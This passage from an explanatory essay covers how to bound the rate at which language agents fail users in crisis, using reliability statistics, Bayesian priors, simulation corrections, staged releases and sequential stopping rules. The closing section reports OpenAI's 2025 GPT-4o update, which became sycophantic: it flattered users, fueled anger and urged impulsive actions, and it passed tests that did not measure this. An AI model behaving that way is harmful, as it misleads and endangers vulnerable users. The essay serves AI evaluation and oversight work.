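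The collection is too small to test how a model handles rare crises. If 0.05% of its conversations ended with a message that showed signs of suicidal thoughts, the sample of 100,000 would contain only about 50 such conversations. A model that handled all 50 well could still fail in 5.8% of conversations like these.

Outsiders could do better if a company let them work with private conversations on its premises. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, announces a pilot in which Transluce and three other organizations assess the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models on site. If such assessors could choose which conversations to replay and could check the graders, the public would no longer have to rely on the developer's account of its forecasts.

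## Can earlier evidence and a staged release make up for missing tests?

Engineers who build aircraft software and self-driving cars have long faced a similar shortage of realistic tests, because their systems must fail so rarely that nobody can observe them for long enough before release. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Even at the maximum allowed rate, seeing one failure would take about 1.1 million years on average with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

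Kalra and Paddock made a similar calculation for self-driving cars in a 2016 RAND report. In 2013, driving in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion another way. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The chance that it runs for another t hours without one is then

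t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance that the program will fail within the next 1,000.

### What carries over to language agents?

The shortage of testing time mostly doesn't apply to language agents. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive an input but that engineers can test quickly. If their system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the 1.1-million-year test would take 16 days. Conversations fit this exception, although flight control doesn't. A developer who runs 1,000 simulated conversations at a time, at five minutes each, can finish 300,000 in 25 hours, which is enough for a 0.001% bound with simulated users.

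Butler and Finelli point out that checking the answers can take longer than running the test. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) add in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, so the limit is now how far engineers can trust the test equipment and the program that checks the results. For a language agent, these are the simulated user and the grader. More computing power also can't make real crises happen sooner.

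Later repairs improve reliability less in both fields, because testers tend to find the most frequent failures first. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives data from a command and control system that engineers repaired after each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

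### Adding prior evidence

A developer usually knows something about an agent before testing it, and Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge. The developer first describes how plausible each value of q is, often with a Beta distribution:

plausibility of q ∝ q^(a − 1) × (1 − q)^(b − 1)

After k failures in n tests, the distribution has the same form, with a + k in place of a and b + n − k in place of b. If a = 1 and no test fails, the 95% upper bound is the value of q that solves (1 − q)^(b + n) = 0.05, so the prior has the same effect as b extra passed tests.

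| Prior | What it assumes before testing | Clean tests needed for a 0.1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | All failure rates are equally plausible | 2,994 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Rates near 0% and 100% are more plausible | about 1,920 |
| Beta(1, 1,000) | 95% chance that q is below 0.3% | 1,995 |
| Beta(1, 2,000) | 95% chance that q is below 0.15% | 995 |

The bound also has a different meaning, which is that q has a 95% chance of being below 0.1%, given the tests and the prior. It is therefore only as reliable as the prior.

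The first two priors are both common choices for someone who claims to know nothing, yet Beta(0.5, 0.5) needs about a third fewer tests than Beta(1, 1). Before any test, Beta(0.5, 0.5) gives q a 2% chance of being below 0.1%, while Beta(1, 1) gives it a 0.1% chance. Few developers could say which of these figures is right. The choice of prior would hardly matter with thousands of tests and many failures, but with no failures it can decide whether the agent passes.

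### The worst prior that fits the evidence

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the prior beliefs they can defend, rather than a complete prior. The method then finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least favorable result. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply it to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a design goal ε, and wants to show that it is below a less demanding limit p. If n tests produce no failures, the lowest confidence consistent with this is

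θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Under the worst prior, a good agent only just meets the goal, and a bad agent is only just over the limit, because a much worse one would probably have failed a test.

In the running example, p is the tolerated rate of 0.1%. Suppose the developer designed the agent to fail only 0.01% of the time.

| Confidence before testing that q is at most 0.01% | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence that q is below 0.1% |
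|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 75% | 2,050 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

Strong prior evidence can therefore replace most of the 2,995 tests, but an assessor who gives even odds that the system meets the design goal needs more tests than the zero-failure rule requires. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for cars. In their analysis, 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers reduces the required 275 million miles to 69 million, while 10% confidence raises the requirement to 476 million. No number of clean tests can support a bound below the design goal, because the assessor has not said how likely lower failure rates are.

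A single failure greatly increases the number of tests this method requires. If the assessor also assumes that no agent can fail less than once in a million crises, one failure raises the number of tests required for the 90% row from 830 to about 7,660. Under what is now the worst prior, a good agent would be nearly perfect, so the failure is strong evidence that this agent is not a good one.

The 90% is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, checked in a similar way, turned out to be as safe as their developers believed. Littlewood and Strigini show that a short record supports only limited confidence. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and we had no opinion about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten good releases would give 92%, if someone had verified all ten and the next release is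 similar.

The remaining doubt can also matter more than the main claim. Strigini (2025) describes a system with a 90% chance of having a failure rate of one in 10 million missions and a 10% chance of having a rate of one in 100. Its expected failure rate is about one in 1,000, almost entirely because of the 10% doubt.

### Does the old version's record still count after retraining?

Zhao and colleagues extend the method to a new version of a system. Let φ be the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the old version passed m tests and the new one passes n, the lowest confidence that the new version meets the limit is A / (A + B + C), where

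- A = (φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)^(m + n), for the case in which both versions are good;
- B = (1 − θ)(1 − p)^(m + n), for the case in which both are bad;
- C = (1 − φ)(1 − l)^m × (1 − p)^n, for the case in which the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is bad.

Here l is the lowest failure rate the assessor considers possible, again one in a million. The formula applies if φ is greater than 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 90% and the old version passed 830 tests, which was enough to certify that version.

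| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Clean tests needed on the new version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 242 |
| 95% | 912 |
| 80% | 2,189 |
| 50% | about 3,700 |

Even with φ at 95%, the new version needs more tests than the old one did, because the assessor had direct evidence that the old version met its design goal but knows only that the new version is probably no worse. More tests of the old version can't remove case C, so with φ at 80%, the new version would still need about 2,240 tests even if the old one had passed 3,000.

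High confidence would be hard to justify after retraining. On OpenAI's deliberately difficult self-harm tests with simulated users, the compliance scores given earlier rose twice and fell twice over four successive model changes, so they don't support a φ of 99%. A developer who changed only the color of a button in the app could justify a much higher φ than one who retrained the model.

The old records also need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study logs that count failures without distinguishing missed dangers from false alarms. They find these logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously. A log of "crisis errors" would have the same weakness if it counted failures to notice a suicidal user together with hotline numbers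 given to people who didn't need them.

### Can a small trial with people correct a large simulation?

Evidence from people can also correct simulated results directly. Suppose a developer tests n scenarios with both people and simulated users, and N further scenarios from the same source with simulated users only. The corrected estimate is

q̂ = simulated failure rate in the N scenarios + (human failure rate − simulated failure rate) in the n scenarios

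This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference. The older method of control variates multiplies both simulated rates by a number chosen to reduce the error. That number is close to zero if the simulator's results are only weakly related to what happens with people.

For example, suppose the agent fails in 20% of 10,000 simulated conversations. In another 400 scenarios, it fails 26% of the time with people and 22% with simulated users. The corrected estimate is 20% + 4%, or 24%. If the two outcomes differ in 40 of the 400 scenarios, the standard error is

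√(0.2 × 0.8 / 10,000 + (0.10 − 0.04²) / 400) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

The 95% margin is 3.2 points, compared with 4.3 for the 400 human conversations alone. Without the simulation, the developer would need about 330 more conversations with people to reach the same margin. This reduction depends on people and simulated users failing in the same scenarios, so it would have been small in Bean and colleagues' medical study, where results from simulated patients were a poor predictor of which cases people found hard.

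The method helps little with rare failures. Suppose the agent fails five times in 10,000 simulated conversations and never in 300 scenarios tested with both simulated users and people. The correction and its estimated error are then both zero, so the method estimates a failure rate of 0.05%, with a margin of about 0.04 percentage points. But 300 conversations with people can't rule out a failure rate of 1%, even if the agent never fails in them. If real users trigger a failure in 0.5% of conversations and simulated users never do, there is a 22% chance that it won't appear in 300 conversations with people.

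Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, warn of the same problem when engineers use a small road test to approve a driving simulator. In their example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). Approval requires 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points. The first simulator reaches only 83%, but an improved one passes.

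Running 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator then gives a narrow interval of 2.7% to 3.0%. That interval applies only to the simulator, and the road test allowed a gap of up to two percentage points between the simulator and the road. When failures are very rare, a small road test will usually contain none, so a simulator that misses the same failures may pass. Road tests are therefore better at showing that a simulator is wrong than at confirming that it is accurate.

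### Releasing to a few users first

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a dilemma in which only large-scale use can remove the uncertainty about a system's safety, but that uncertainty makes large-scale use hard to justify. The usual compromise is to start small. Liu, Boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, note that Waymo's driverless taxis were open to the public in 10 US cities by early 2026.

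Each week, the assistant in the running example handles conversations with 15,000 users in crisis. Suppose its developer gives a new version to a random share of users.

| Share of users | Crises per week | Time to reach 2,995 clean crises | Failures in the first week if q is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 150 | 20 weeks | 7 or 8 |
| 10% | 1,500 | 2 weeks | 75 |
| 100% | 15,000 | 1.4 days | 750 |

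The number of people in crisis who must use the unproven version is the same in every row. A smaller stage spreads them over a longer time, so the developer can stop before many are harmed. But the delay also harms users if the new version is better than the old one. In a 1% stage, a service with 10,000 weekly users would have about one crisis every seven weeks and would need almost 400 years to reach the bound.

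Somebody has to find and read the relevant conversations. The detector described earlier, which catches 90% of users in crisis and wrongly flags one in 1,000 others, would flag about 235 users a week during a 1% stage. Clinicians could review that many, but they wouldn't see the 15 users in crisis it missed, and those may be the ones who only hint at their distress.

The weeks are not fully independent either. If the same 1% of users keep the new version and each person in crisis stays in crisis for four weeks, the 3,000 user-weeks come from only 750 people. In the worst case, this raises the bound from 0.1% to 0.4%.

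*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes deciding how fast to expand by calculating how much longer a system can operate before the chance of an accident exceeds an accepted level. This suits failures so severe that the developer hopes to see none. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an agent that has handled 3,000 crises without a failure has a 90% chance of handling the next 333 without one. Those 333 crises would take more than two weeks to occur with 1% of users, but less than four hours with all of them. Bishop and colleagues replace the formula with conservative Bayesian inference, so good evidence from before release can justify a faster expansion.

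Failures at every stage of a release affect real people, most of whom won't know they are part of a test. Simulated tests and replayed conversations can remove the worst versions of the agent before anyone in danger uses one, but they can't replace a staged release.

### Checking the results every week

A developer will want to check the results of a staged release often, but the bounds given so far are valid for only one planned check. If the developer expanded the release as soon as the 95% bound fell below 0.1%, with zero to three failures, an agent with q = 0.1% would have about an 11% chance of passing instead of 5%.

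Sequential tests, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, solve this problem. The developer keeps a score that starts at 1 and compares two hypotheses, failure rates of 0.01% and 0.1%. Each clean crisis multiplies the score by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, and each failure multiplies it by 0.0001/0.001, or 0.1. The agent passes if the score reaches 20.

If q is really 0.1%, the score neither rises nor falls on average, so it has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. The developer can therefore check the score every week, or after every conversation, and still have 95% confidence. With no failures, the agent passes after 3,327 crises, 11% more than the zero-failure rule requires. Each failure adds about 2,560 crises, which take 17 weeks to accumulate at 1% of users and less than two weeks at 10%.

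The developer can use a second score to decide when to stop the release. This score compares a failure rate of 1% with one of 0.1%, so each failure multiplies it by 10 and each crisis handled without failure multiplies it by about 0.991. If the score reaches 20, the developer withdraws the new version. Two failures among the first 150 crises are enough to reach that threshold. In a 1% stage, an agent with q = 5% would almost certainly be withdrawn within a week, while one with q = 0.1% would have at most a 5% chance of ever triggering the rule.

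An agent with q = 1% would have only a 44% chance of two failures in the first week, so this rule limits the harm but doesn't prevent it. As in tests before release, a single severe failure should stop the rollout.

### A trial that measured the wrong thing

These rules work only for failures that somebody is counting. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its tests.

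OpenAI had run its usual automated tests, and the results were generally good, but none of the tests used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. It had also given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it when their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage were compared with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

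A larger trial with the same measures would probably not have helped. People often like flattery, so more users would only have made the misleading result more precise. OpenAI thinks training on users' ratings may have contributed to the sycophancy. Several other changes had each looked beneficial when tested alone, but may have caused it in combination.

The release left little time to react, because it began on a Thursday and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Releasing the update to 1% of users first would have exposed about five million people a week, but OpenAI would still have had to notice the problem among them.

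OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy, let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when the measurements look good, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early. Volunteers may find new kinds of problems, but they are unlikely to represent users in crisis. A developer can also have people read a random sample of conversations from the trial without a list of failures to look for. If a new kind of bad behavior appears in 1% of conversations, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one example, though the readers still have to recognize it.
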